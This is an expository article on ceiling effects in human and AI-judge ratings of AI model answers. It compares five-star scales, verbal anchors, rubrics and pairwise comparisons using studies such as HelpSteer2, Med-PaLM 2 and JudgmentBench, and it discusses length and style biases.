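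The raters agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Before starting, each had to match at least 80% of expert ratings on practice material. Such training helps people use a scale in the same way, but raters can agree closely about faithfulness to a reference and still miss that one answer is better than another. The study therefore supports the claim that the eight systems are similarly faithful, but it doesn't show whether they are equally good.

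### Equal averages and opposed preferences

Two answers can also have the same average rating because people disagree about them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 25 ratings from 1 to 5 for each of 15 answers to 50 prompts, and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. Most datasets have far fewer opinions per answer (HelpSteer2 usually has three), too few to show whether people are divided.

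Jiang and colleagues found that people often disagreed about which answer was better, even though the answers' average ratings were often similar. In an invented example, 25 people rate two metaphors, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Thirteen give the river a 5 and the weaver a 3, and the other twelve do the reverse. Everyone has a strong preference, but the averages are 4.04 and 3.96. If all 25 people had instead given both metaphors a 4, the averages would be almost the same, even though nobody had a preference.

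The standard deviation is about 1 for each metaphor and 0 for each answer in the other pair, so it distinguishes the two cases. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone picks the same category and highest when the choices are spread evenly over all of them. Entropy ignores the order of the categories, so thirteen 5s and twelve 4s have the same entropy as thirteen 5s and twelve 1s, although the second group is far more divided. The standard deviation is therefore worth checking as well.

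A ceiling can hide even this disagreement. If all 25 people were generous enough to give 5 to any decent metaphor, both would average 5.00 with no spread, and the ratings would look like unanimous approval of two equal answers. Making each person choose one would reveal the split, with 13 votes for the river and 12 for the weaver. But 25 people with no preference could easily produce the same count by choosing at random. Asking them again some days later would help distinguish the two cases, because people with a real preference would mostly repeat their choice.

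Jiang and colleagues infer from similar average ratings that several answers can be equally good. That is reasonable if quality means average approval, but a particular user may still prefer one answer to another. A product that always gave the river answer would disappoint the twelve people who prefer the weaver.

They also found that reward models and language models acting as judges matched average human ratings less closely among answers of similar quality. Part of that drop is automatic, because correlations usually shrink when the answers differ less, as they did for coherence in HelpSteer2, even if the judge's errors stay the same size.

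### How to tell which case it is

A team can combine these checks into a procedure. The first three steps use ratings the team may already have, and the last two require new judgements.

1. Calculate the top-box share separately for each attribute, model and type of prompt. A high share shows where to look, but not why the scores are high.
2. Look at the whole distribution as well as its spread. Two models with the same top-box share can differ in how often they fail badly.
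3. Check agreement between raters, using both the percentage of identical scores and kappa. If nearly all scores are 5, the percentage will be high and kappa may be low, and neither shows that the answers are equal.
4. Plant answers of known quality among the ordinary rating tasks. Take an excellent answer and make a slightly worse copy, for instance by removing a necessary warning. Then see whether raters score the original higher.
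5. Take pairs of answers that share the top score and ask new raters which is better.

Adding last year's answers to the set being rated, as suggested earlier, tests whether raters' standards have moved. Researchers can also add an answer and a deliberately worsened copy of it to test whether the ratings can reflect a difference at all. If raters still give five stars to an answer after a vital safety warning is removed, they may not be reading carefully, but missing a slightly clumsy sentence is no great concern. Testing flaws of several sizes will show roughly how large a flaw must be before it affects the ratings.

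The fifth step is practical on a large scale, since NVIDIA later collected comparisons of HelpSteer2 answers in HelpSteer2-Preference. The interface should randomize which answer appears first, because some raters may favour a position. If the pairs come from two models, the team can count how often each model wins. In the earlier example, about 100 comparisons were enough to detect a model that won 63.8% of the time.

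The count is less simple when the team wants to know about individual answers, since neither answer in a pair has a label whose wins it could add up. Instead, two raters can judge each pair independently. If each picks the better answer with probability p, they agree with this probability:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Raters who choose at random agree on 50% of pairs. If p is 75%, raters agree on 62.5%, and the team needs about 125 pairs to detect the difference from chance with the same power and test as before. If p is 63.8%, raters agree on 53.8%, and the team needs about 1,350 pairs. Having more raters judge each pair reduces the number of pairs needed.

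Agreement above chance shows that raters perceive a difference, but not that the difference is one of quality. They may all prefer the longer answer, for example. The planted pairs provide a check, because the team knows which of those answers is better. The results of the last two steps point to different explanations:

| Scores for planted pairs | Comparisons of answers with equal top scores | Likely explanation |
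|---|---|---|
| The better answer scores higher | Raters choose as if at random | The answers are about equally good, as far as these raters can tell |
| The better answer scores higher | Raters agree on a winner | The scale misses differences smaller than the planted ones |
| Both get the top score | Raters agree on a winner | A ceiling effect |
| Both get the top score | Raters choose as if at random, even on planted pairs | The raters can't see the difference, so the team needs experts |
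| The better answer scores higher | Raters disagree with each other but repeat their own choices | People want different things |

The explanation may vary by prompt. If most prompts in the sample are easy, the comparisons will look random overall even if one model is clearly better on the hard ones. The team should run the last two steps separately for easy and hard prompts.

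## Can a finer or better-worded scale solve the problem?

To repair an absolute rating scale, a team needs a cut point between the good answers and the excellent ones. It can add cut points, move the existing ones, or keep the scale and use harder prompts so that fewer answers lie above the last cut point.

### More categories and sliders

Extra categories help only if raters use them to divide the good answers. In the earlier example, two strong models had average qualities of 2.5 and 3.0, and the last cut point was at 1.5. The same formula gives the number of ratings needed to tell them apart on other scales:

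| Scale | Ratings needed per model |
|---|---|
| Five stars | 184 |
| Eight categories, with new cut points at −1, 0 and 1 | 198 |
| Six categories, with one new cut point at 2.75 | 83 |
| An ideal slider with no upper end | 63 |

The eight-category scale does slightly worse than five stars. Its new cut points all lie below the level of the strong models, so they mainly give more weight to an occasional poor answer, which adds noise to the average. Adding one category in the right place provides most of the benefit of the ideal slider.

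A slider still has an upper end, and a rater who gives five stars to any response without a fault can drag the slider to 100 for the same reason. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows how little the number of points can matter. Language models rated their own work on several ten-point scales, and 37.3% of their confidence scores were 10 out of 10, while only 6.0% of their effort scores were 1, the best score on that scale. Human raters may behave differently.

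Survey research on people is inconclusive about whether more points are better, according to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of how rating scales affect language models that score texts. The study also describes experiments in which the numbers printed on a scale changed people's answers. When researchers labelled a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7, responses moved towards the positive end, a shift that would make a ceiling effect worse. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that language models acting as judges agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale.

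*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested several formats for human raters against best-worst scaling, a more expensive method. A rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst, which settles the order of five of the six possible pairs. In the iterated version, raters sort the items into three groups by comparing each one with a high and a low example, then do the same within each group. Three rounds produce 27 ordered levels. This method has no fixed ceiling because raters can always divide the top group again, but each round requires them to go through all the items again.

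Han and colleagues asked crowd workers how positive 100 Amazon product reviews were, with ten ratings per review in each format. A seven-point scale and a slider were equally reliable, with a coefficient of 0.74 for a single rating, compared with 0.64 for a blank line that raters clicked on. Averages from the seven-point scale and the slider also correlated equally well (0.88) with the reviewers' own star ratings. But the slider was the fastest format, and it came closest to the best-worst ranking when each review had only one rating.

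They conclude that researchers can comfortably use direct ratings in place of iterated best-worst scaling. That is reasonable for sorting reviews that range from hostile to delighted, but a correlation over the whole range can be high even if a format fails to separate the items at the top. They also collected slider ratings of 8,000 conversational replies by people and early chatbots, and different raters' scores correlated at only about 0.3. They did not try other formats on the replies, so the result doesn't count against sliders in particular, but a finer scale is of limited use when raters disagree this much.

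### A top category that few answers earn

Changing the words on a scale can move the last cut point without adding categories. Garg and Johari (2018) tested this in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, on the freelancing marketplace where Filippas and colleagues had found rating inflation. For 90 days, the site added a private question to its feedback form and randomly assigned clients to different versions of it. Two versions asked "How would you rate this freelancer overall?" and offered six choices, either the numbers 0 to 5 or the labels terrible, mediocre, good, great, phenomenal and "best possible freelancer!" Other versions asked clients to compare the freelancer with their expectations or with others they had hired.

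On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were fives, while the top category on each verbal scale received at most 35.8%. The site assigned clients to the scales at random, so differences in freelancer quality can't explain the gap. If latent quality follows a standard normal distribution, the cut point for the top rating was about −0.86 on the numeric scale and at least 0.36 on the verbal scales, a difference of more than one standard deviation.

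The verbal ratings were also more informative. Clients who called someone the best freelancer they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to hire that person again during the test, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a numeric five. Clients who gave any lower number almost never rehired the freelancer, so five of the six numeric categories covered different degrees of dissatisfaction.

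Telling clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score made no detectable difference. This is encouraging for AI ratings because it suggests that the wording can work without changing what raters think is at stake. Garg and Johari also found that the choice of words mattered more than the number the site assigned to each category when calculating averages.

But the effect may wear off. Average ratings did not visibly rise over the 90 days, but among clients who submitted at least ten ratings, scores gradually rose as they gave more, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings. Few clients hire that many freelancers in three months, but a paid annotator might rate 100 AI answers in a few days. A team that adopts such a scale should check whether each annotator's share of top scores is rising.

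The top category can also be too exclusive. If its cut point were at 5.5, the two strong models would reach it on only 0.1% and 0.6% of their answers, so it would hardly help to separate them. The right wording depends on how good the models are and will need to change as they improve. The standard for "Best I've seen" partly adjusts on its own, because raters compare each answer with their own experience, but the same answer may then score lower next year than it does today.

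### Harder prompts and narrower comparisons

Harder prompts lower the quality of the answers without changing the scale. If they lowered both strong models' averages by 2.5, to 0 and 0.5, the team would need 69 ratings of each model instead of 184. Google's researchers wrote adversarial questions to test the limits of Med-PaLM 2, a medical model.

This calculation assumes that the gap between the models stays the same on harder prompts, but the gap may widen, or both models may fail equally. The choice of prompts can also be unfair to one model, as when a team compares its current model with a new one on prompts that the current model answered badly. Collecting failures from both models would be fairer. Better answers to hard prompts also may not matter to users who mostly ask easy questions.

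Raters may also undo the benefit by expecting less of answers to hard prompts. Their standards depend partly on what else they are rating, as *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) showed with computer-generated voices. Range-equalizing bias is the tendency to spread scores over the whole scale regardless of how good the samples are.

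In an earlier test, 304 listeners had rated recordings from 187 systems, a few of which were real human speakers. Cooper and Yamagishi ranked the systems by their average scores and ran new tests on the top 93, 46, 23 and 11. They recruited 200 native English speakers, who rated each recording from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). The 11 best systems, five of them human speakers, appeared in every test, so their scores show the effect of narrowing the set:

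| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 (out of 55 pairs) | Largest drop in any system's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (earlier test) | 304 | 2 | – |
| 93 | 128 | 11 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 | 1.28 |

None of the top 11 systems received a 1 in the earlier test, but many of their recordings did when listeners heard only those systems. Listeners raised their cut points partway, into the range where the good systems differed. They did not abandon their absolute standards, since high scores were still more common than low ones.

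More ratings can't explain the whole increase in significant differences, because the test of 93 systems found 11 such differences with less than half as many ratings per system as the original. The exact numbers are less certain. In the smallest test, 24 listeners each rated 16 recordings from every system, so each listener's tastes affected 16 of a system's ratings. The correction for multiple comparisons may also have been stricter in the larger tests, since 187 systems make 17,391 pairs and 11 make 55. Some of the drop in scores could also come from luck, because a system that entered the top 11 partly by chance would be expected to score lower on a second test. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the original ranking of the system that lost 1.28 points was unreliable.

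A team that wants to rank excellent models should therefore leave mediocre ones out of the test. Suppose raters saw only the two strong models and moved all their cut points up by 2.75, centring the cut points between them. The same models' average ratings would change from 4.82 and 4.93 to 2.76 and 3.24, making the gap more than four times as large.

The drawback is that scores from different tests are no longer comparable. Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, a speech system whose published average was 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Better competitors may have lowered its scores, but Cooper and Yamagishi don't claim to know the cause, because the listeners, sentences and other details also differed. When a study they cite tested three older systems alongside four modern ones, the older systems' scores fell by a full point, and a significant difference between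 two of them disappeared.

This complicates the earlier suggestion to mix last year's answers into this year's rating tasks. If the new answers are much better, the old ones may score lower by contrast, which could hide a general fall in raters' standards. A safer check is to give some raters a batch with the same mix of answers as last year's. The team can use that batch to monitor standards and a separate, narrow test to rank its best models.

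### Written anchors and a second answer

Anchors are descriptions or examples that show raters what each score means. They give different raters the same cut points and should make those cut points less likely to drift, but they don't prevent drift altogether. Cooper and Yamagishi describe experiments in which listeners heard the same reference and anchor recordings every time, yet scores changed with the proportion of good recordings in the test.

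*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from Meta, combines anchors with a second answer for comparison. It contains ratings of AI answers in 47 language varieties for fluency, tone, local tone and local accuracy. Annotators received a rubric (a written description of what earns each score) with examples, and had to pass a screening test. They saw two answers to the same prompt and scored each from 1 to 5, with ties allowed.

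The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa) of 0.84. Their ratings averaged 3.80 with a standard deviation of 1.20, so at most about half can have been fives. However, every annotator had the rubric and saw both answers. With no comparison group that lacked one or the other, we can't tell from the human ratings which of them helped, or whether the answers from those older models just varied in quality.

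MENLO's controlled comparisons used language models as judges. Whitehouse and colleagues had eight models score answers either one at a time or in pairs, then checked how often the models' scores agreed with human scores on which answer was better or whether the two were tied. Seeing both answers raised agreement by about 15 percentage points on average, and from 42% to 59% for GPT-4.1. Adding a rubric raised agreement by 2.5 points when the judge saw one answer and by about one point when it saw two.

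When judges saw one answer at a time, giving them three graded examples made their scores more accurate but barely changed how often they identified the better answer. One example had a score of 1 or 2, one had a 3, and one had a 4 or 5. A judge could learn from these what a good answer looks like, but not what separates a 4 from a 5. To teach that distinction, a team would need at least one example of a 4 and one of a 5, with an explanation of why only the second earns a 5.

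People may not gain as much from seeing a second answer as these judges did. The annotators who gave the human scores saw both answers, so a judge that also saw both was working under the same conditions as the people it had to match. Language models and people can also use the scale differently. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained a model to write better answers, human raters put the improvement at 0.36 points, while one of the judges put it at 0.86 for the same ten languages.

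Scoring two answers side by side probably still helps human raters somewhat. A rater who sees answers A and B together can notice that A is better and give B a 4, even if B would have earned a 5 by itself. The same rater also scores both answers, so a strict or generous rater affects both equally. But B's score now depends on the answer it is paired with, and it might have kept its 5 beside a weak one. A team that wants a score for each answer should pair each one with several others at random and average its scores. Some raters will still give both answers a 5.

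### Why products keep thumbs

Most users won't read a rubric the way paid annotators will. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, interviewed 13 eBay users as they tried a prototype feedback tool. Participants preferred thumbs to most alternatives. They were unsure what a five-star scale was meant to rate, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". Some of the 24 eBay staff who evaluated existing feedback tools also thought five levels might be too precise for the question. Frik and colleagues recommend thumbs because they take less mental effort.

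This small study, which eBay funded and co-wrote, provides evidence about what users find comfortable. It did not measure how well either format distinguishes better answers from worse ones. The main task was to report a problem, such as an inaccurate or offensive reply, and a thumbs down is usually enough for that. Reporting a problem is different from saying that one good reply was better than another.

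For the two strong models in the earlier example, thumbs would have to attract about 4.4 times as many votes as stars to be equally useful, and Frik and colleagues did not test whether they do. A product could also keep the two buttons but define a thumbs up as "excellent". If users placed that cut point at 2.75, about 97 votes per model would be enough, instead of 815. But many users would probably ignore the new label because they already know what a thumb means.

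Follow-up questions can also separate good replies from excellent ones. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 AI features, of which 32 collected feedback. Nearly all of those 32 asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. About half of the interview participants thought ready-made options would also be useful after a thumbs up. One option could be "better than I expected", which would add a category above a plain thumbs up without making the first click harder. However, only users willing to click twice would choose it.

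## Does comparing two answers recover the difference?

A rater who compares two answers doesn't need a cut point between good and excellent, so a comparison should produce a winner even when both answers would get five stars. In practice, comparisons do reveal differences that scores miss, but these can partly be differences in length.

### Answers with the same score

The most direct test is to take answers with equal scores and see whether people still prefer one. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations between Amazon Alexa customers and a prize-winning chatbot. Customers rated from one to five how likely they were to talk to it again, and 44% of the scores were fives. According to Liang and colleagues, Amazon's team had noticed in several internal studies that users who gave several conversations the same score still had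 a clear order of preference among them. A ceiling effect would produce this pattern, but the paper reports it second-hand and without figures.

Experts also compared about 400 pairs of these conversations. They disagreed with the order of the customers' scores in 15.7% of pairs when the scores were four points apart and in 45% when the scores were one point apart, so a one-point difference predicted the experts' choice little better than chance. But the experts read transcripts of conversations that the customers had taken part in, and the two groups may have cared about different things.

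HelpSteer2-Preference avoids that problem because the same annotators used both formats. They scored two answers one at a time, then said which they preferred, with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. They take this as evidence that preferences separate answers more finely than a five-point scale.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because annotators who saw no difference could also have produced it. Each pair went to between three and five annotators. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar votes, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number, and a preference counted as consistent if the result wasn't zero. Suppose that annotators choose at random between "slightly better" for one answer and "slightly better" for the other:

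| Votes on the pair | Chance of a "consistent" preference from random votes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100% |

With three votes, all three must agree for a nonzero score, because a two-to-one split averages a third of a point, which rounds to zero. With five votes, at least three always agree, and the procedure keeps those three. If 27% of the pairs had five votes and the rest had three, random voting would produce 45.5%.

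Equal final scores can also hide a difference that the annotators recorded. Wang and colleagues averaged each answer's helpfulness scores and rounded the result, so an answer scored 3, 3 and 4 and another scored 3, 3 and 2 both end up with a 3.

According to the published percentages, about 27% of all pairs had equal helpfulness scores, and the comparison produced a preference in 45.5% of those, or about 12% of all pairs. In another 7.4% of all pairs, the scores differed but the comparison produced no overall preference. In total, the comparison left 22% of pairs undecided, a modest gain over the 27% with equal scores.

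These figures all include equal pairs from across the scale, so two answers that both scored 1 count just like two that both scored 4. A stricter test would use only pairs in which both answers got the top score, give each pair the same number of new raters, and keep every vote.

### A medical model and physicians

Google's evaluation of Med-PaLM 2, a now-obsolete model, is the clearest case of researchers changing the rating format after finding a ceiling effect. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) first asked physicians to rate answers to 140 consumer health questions one at a time, without knowing whether a model or another physician had written them. On each of 12 measures, 87% to 99% of ratings were in the best category for both the model and the physicians, and no difference between the two was statistically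 significant.

They then showed physicians two answers to the same question, one from each source, and asked which was better in nine respects, with ties allowed. This time they used 1,066 questions. The physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2 in eight of the nine respects. Five of them match a question from the individual ratings fairly closely:

| Measure | Ratings in the best category (Med-PaLM 2, physicians) | Comparisons won (Med-PaLM 2, physicians) | Ties |
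|---|---|---|---|
| Fits medical consensus | 91.7%, 92.1% | 72.9%, 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Leaves out nothing important | 88.1%, 87.1% | 64.0%, 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Low likelihood of harm | 95.5%, 97.1% | 44.5%, 6.7% | 48.8% |
| Free of demographic bias | 97.1%, 97.1% | 4.3%, 1.3% | 94.3% |
| Free of inaccurate or irrelevant content | 90.0%, 97.1% | 14.1%, 26.6% | 59.4% |

The paired comparison also used more than seven times as many questions as the individual ratings, which Singhal and colleagues describe as largely underpowered. But the larger sample explains little of the contrast. If the physicians had compared answers to only 140 questions and voted in the same proportions, Med-PaLM 2 would have won by about 102 votes to 17 on medical consensus and by 62 to 9 on likelihood of harm, both margins far beyond chance. Of its eight advantages, only the one on demographic bias, at about six votes to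 two, would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

The wording of the questions explains more. Physicians who rate a single answer decide whether it fits the medical consensus, and nearly every answer does. When comparing two answers, they decide which fits it better, and they can prefer one without finding any fault in the other, so the ratings and the comparisons can both be right.

It is less certain what the physicians preferred, because Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer. On the 140 questions, its median answer had 794 characters and the median physician answer had 337.5. A longer answer can include more relevant facts, and in the comparison on medical knowledge, the physicians judged which answer mentioned such facts. Med-PaLM 2 won that comparison by 80.1% to 8.8%, its widest margin. It lost only on inaccurate or irrelevant content, where extra length is a disadvantage. Singhal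 and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model in both formats.

Their results also support two remedies from the previous section, harder prompts and a top category that few answers earn. On the ordinary questions, Med-PaLM 2's answers fitted the medical consensus in 91.7% of ratings, and those of its predecessor, Med-PaLM, did in 92.9%. On 240 questions written to expose weaknesses, the difference was clear, with shares of 76.9% for Med-PaLM 2 and 58.5% for Med-PaLM. When people without medical training rated answers to the original 140 questions, they called 64.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers "extremely helpful" but only 17.1% of Med-PaLM's.

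### When researchers decide which answer is better

In these studies nobody knows which answer is better, so raters could clearly prefer the worse one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tried to solve this by creating answers that were meant to differ in quality. They took 30 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers to each task at each of three levels. The prompt told the model to be "intermediate", "good" or "excellent" in six respects, such as precision, completeness and nuance.

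The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against a rubric or compared the three possible pairs, with a winner required each time. The rubric was a checklist, written by legal experts, that awarded points for particular content and deducted them for errors. The lawyers alternated between the two formats from task to task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

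| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rubric tie counts as half a judgement for the higher level. For each task, the rank correlation is 1 if the three levels come out in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places, and −1 if the order is reversed.

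The correlations make the gap between the formats look much bigger than the individual judgements do, because they combine all the lawyers' judgements on a task. Each pair of levels received 17 comparisons per task on average. If each lawyer independently picks the higher level 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it 93% of the time. At 54.2%, a majority of 17 will pick it only about 64% of the time. The correlations are therefore the relevant figures for a team with 17 lawyers per task, while the first row is more useful to a team with one. More lawyers would help the rubric only if its criteria reward the intended qualities. Yang and colleagues point out that otherwise a larger sample will measure the wrong thing more precisely.

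### How much of the preference was for length

Length could have influenced many of the lawyers' choices. The answer from the higher level was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. But the lawyers can't have chosen the longer answer every time, or they would have favoured the higher level in 99.3% of comparisons.

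Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge new versions of pairs they had already seen. Each new pair kept the "excellent" answer but replaced the weaker one with another answer at the same lower level. The old weaker answer had been shorter than the "excellent" one, and the new one was written to be longer by about the same amount. In 300 of these matched comparisons, the lawyers chose the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original pairs.

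They split the original advantage into two parts with a simple model. Let L be the effect of being longer and Q the effect of everything else:

share before = 50% + Q + L

share after = 50% + Q − L

L is half the difference between the two shares, or 13.3 percentage points. Q is then 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. With length balanced, the "excellent" answer would win about 57% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for Q is wide, from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

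This model assumes that reversing the lengths changes nothing else. But a longer "intermediate" answer may also contain more useful analysis, since considering more exceptions in legal work takes more words. Some of the model's length effect would then be due to quality, so Yang and colleagues don't claim to have measured a bias.

Under the assumptions used earlier, a study needs about 45 comparisons to distinguish 70.3% from a coin toss, but about 400 to distinguish 57%. A team that plans for 45 comparisons and then controls for length will probably be unable to distinguish its result from chance.

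A simpler check, sorting the original comparisons by difference in length, would have missed the effect. When Yang and colleagues did this, the higher level won 64.0% of the quarter of pairs closest in length and 65.7% of the quarter with the widest gaps. Because the higher-level answer was longer in almost every pair, these figures could show only whether a bigger gap had a bigger effect. To see the effect of being longer at all, they had to reverse which answer was longer.

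The intended order may not match the answers' actual quality, because it is based on what the prompt asked for, not what the model achieved. Before the study, the AI model GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one in only 69 of 100 pairs. Yang and colleagues chose levels that were hard to tell apart because easy pairs would have caused another ceiling effect. Lawyers with 20 or more years of experience picked the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years picked it in 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have read less carefully or been less impressed by thoroughness.

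### A rubric that failed without a ceiling

Yang and colleagues checked for a general ceiling effect and found none, so the rubric's poor result was not due to lawyers giving nearly full marks to everything. The lawyers' scores covered the whole range of available points, but their order was only weakly related to the intended order.

The results on individual criteria are part of the explanation. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A tie could mean that both answers earned the point or that both missed it, so the ties aren't evidence of a ceiling on each criterion either. In the remaining quarter, the higher-level answer did better only slightly more often than it did worse. For example, "excellent" answers got more points than "intermediate" ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in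 10.5%.

Penalties weren't the main problem, because removing all deductions from the lawyers' scores raised the share of tasks in which "excellent" scored above "intermediate" only from 57% to 63%. The rubrics weren't obviously about the wrong subject, since 80% of a sample of 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities that the prompt had varied. But most of those criteria matched completeness, and a checklist like that may have few points for sharper judgement or better handling of ambiguity.

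If a team can't rank two models from their scores, the scale isn't necessarily saturated. When the scores are spread out, adding categories at the top won't help, and the criteria may leave out whatever makes one answer better. Comparing two answers lets raters use criteria that nobody wrote down. This is useful when experts recognise good work more easily than they can define it, but there is a risk that raters will judge answers by length.

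### Agreement between raters

Comparisons can also help by making raters more consistent. Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, tested this on computer-generated gestures. One hundred people watched videos of a talking avatar and judged how human its movements looked. Each person judged ten pairs of videos, once by choosing the more human-like video or calling the two equal, and once by rating each video from "not at all" to "extremely" human-like.

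Averaged over 12 people, judgements had a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Ratings would need about 25 people to reach 0.77, according to the standard formula relating reliability to the number of raters. Comparisons were also faster, taking 25 seconds per page instead of 31.

One likely reason is that strict and generous raters give different scores even when they agree on which answer is better, and a comparison records only which answer they prefer. An analyst could also remove much of this disagreement from ratings by subtracting one answer's score from the other's for each rater.

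The gain in reliability didn't change the conclusions. In both formats, the gap was larger between the models that were far apart in an earlier study than between those that were close. Wolfert and Kucherenko conclude that neither format is better for ranking the videos by quality. Their results don't cover a saturated scale, where most videos get the top rating.

Comparisons don't guarantee much agreement, either. In *JudgmentBench*, two lawyers who compared the same levels for the same task favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. The agreement formula in the section on equal answers gives almost the same figure for raters who each pick the higher level 66.9% of the time. A team that collects two votes per pair can therefore expect many split votes, even when one answer is better.

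### Irrelevant features in close pairs

When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a judge has to choose between them on some other basis. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with language models as judges, so their results don't directly apply to people. They told a model to rewrite answers to be more assertive, more wordy or more flattering, while leaving the facts alone.

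In one experiment, every prompt came with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The judges had to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. When both answers followed all three but one had a new style, the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, even though the instructions allowed ties. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, they gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs.

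In another experiment, with open-ended questions, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, restyled the rejected answer and asked again. The judge switched to the restyled answer in about 35% of comparisons, but the absolute scores changed order in only about 9%. They conclude that absolute scores are more robust and recommend them for tasks such as following instructions or getting facts right.

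However, a scale can be robust because it is insensitive. If a judge gives every decent answer a 7, its scores won't change with the style, but they won't rise when the answer improves either. The high share of identical scores in the formatting experiment is correct, since both answers followed all the rules, but a ceiling would produce the same result.

Tripathi and colleagues partly answer this objection with a further test. They wrote answers that broke one, two or three of the rules and made those answers more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, but the answer that followed all the rules still received higher absolute scores. Breaking a formatting rule is a definite mistake, so the test shows that absolute scores can reflect plain faults, but not whether they can separate a good answer from an excellent one.

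Some of the switches on open-ended questions may also be reasonable. A more confident tone can improve advice or creative writing, and these questions have no answer key to show that a switch was wrong. Judges may also switch after any rewording. The study couldn't measure how often that happens because it tested only the three styles, without a neutral paraphrase. The judges were four open models from 2024 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and newer models have since surpassed them.

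*JudgmentBench* seems to contradict these results. Yang and colleagues tried eight AI judges, most of them more recent, and all eight recovered the intended order better when comparing answers than when scoring them with the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons and 46.5% of rubric judgements. But in *JudgmentBench*, the longer answer was nearly always the one meant to win, so a judge that favours length would look accurate. Tripathi and colleagues instead added the attractive style to an answer that was no better than its rival, or worse, so a judge that favours style would look unreliable. Both results make sense if comparisons make judges more sensitive to every difference, relevant or not.

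People may be sensitive in the same way. The lawyers' choices shifted by 26.7 percentage points when the weaker answer became the longer one. Nobody repeated that test with the rubric, so we can't tell whether comparing answers made the lawyers more sensitive to length. A team can test for this by adding planted pairs to the earlier check, each with an answer and a copy that is longer or more confident but no more useful. If raters consistently prefer the copy, they will probably also favor longer or more confident answers when they compare two real models.

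### Better doesn't mean good

A poor method can win most of its comparisons with a very poor one, and Wolfert and Kucherenko warn against taking such a win rate as a sign of high quality.

Comparisons also miss a change that affects both models equally. Suppose a faulty search tool lowers the quality of both strong models in the invented example by 2 points. The better one still wins 63.8% of comparisons, but the average star ratings fall from 4.82 and 4.93 to 3.48 and 3.93. The five-star scale therefore shows that both models have become worse, even though it separates them poorly when they work well.

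Comparing each model with a fixed set of reference answers restores some of this information. Singhal and colleagues did something similar when they compared a model's answers with physicians' answers. If a model that used to beat the physicians 73% of the time began to win only half as often, its developers would know something had gone wrong. But this comparison also saturates once two models both beat the physicians nearly every time. The developers then can't tell from those results which model is better, and they need stronger reference answers.

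Direct comparisons also multiply quickly as a team adds models. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three models make 3 pairs and ten make 45. Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend ratings when there are more than three methods and every pair needs its own comparison. A statistical model such as Bradley-Terry can rank ten models without covering all 45 pairs, but it assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength. Individual judgements don't always fit that assumption. Tripathi and colleagues found that two older AI judges preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 7.6% and 10.8% of cases. Scores for single answers can't produce this contradiction, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, A must score above C.

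Unlike a vote, a rubric also records where an answer gained or lost points. If a law firm knows only that its lawyers prefer one model, it can choose that model, but it can't tell the other model's developer what to fix. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the formats, for instance by having raters read the criteria and then compare the answers instead of adding up points.

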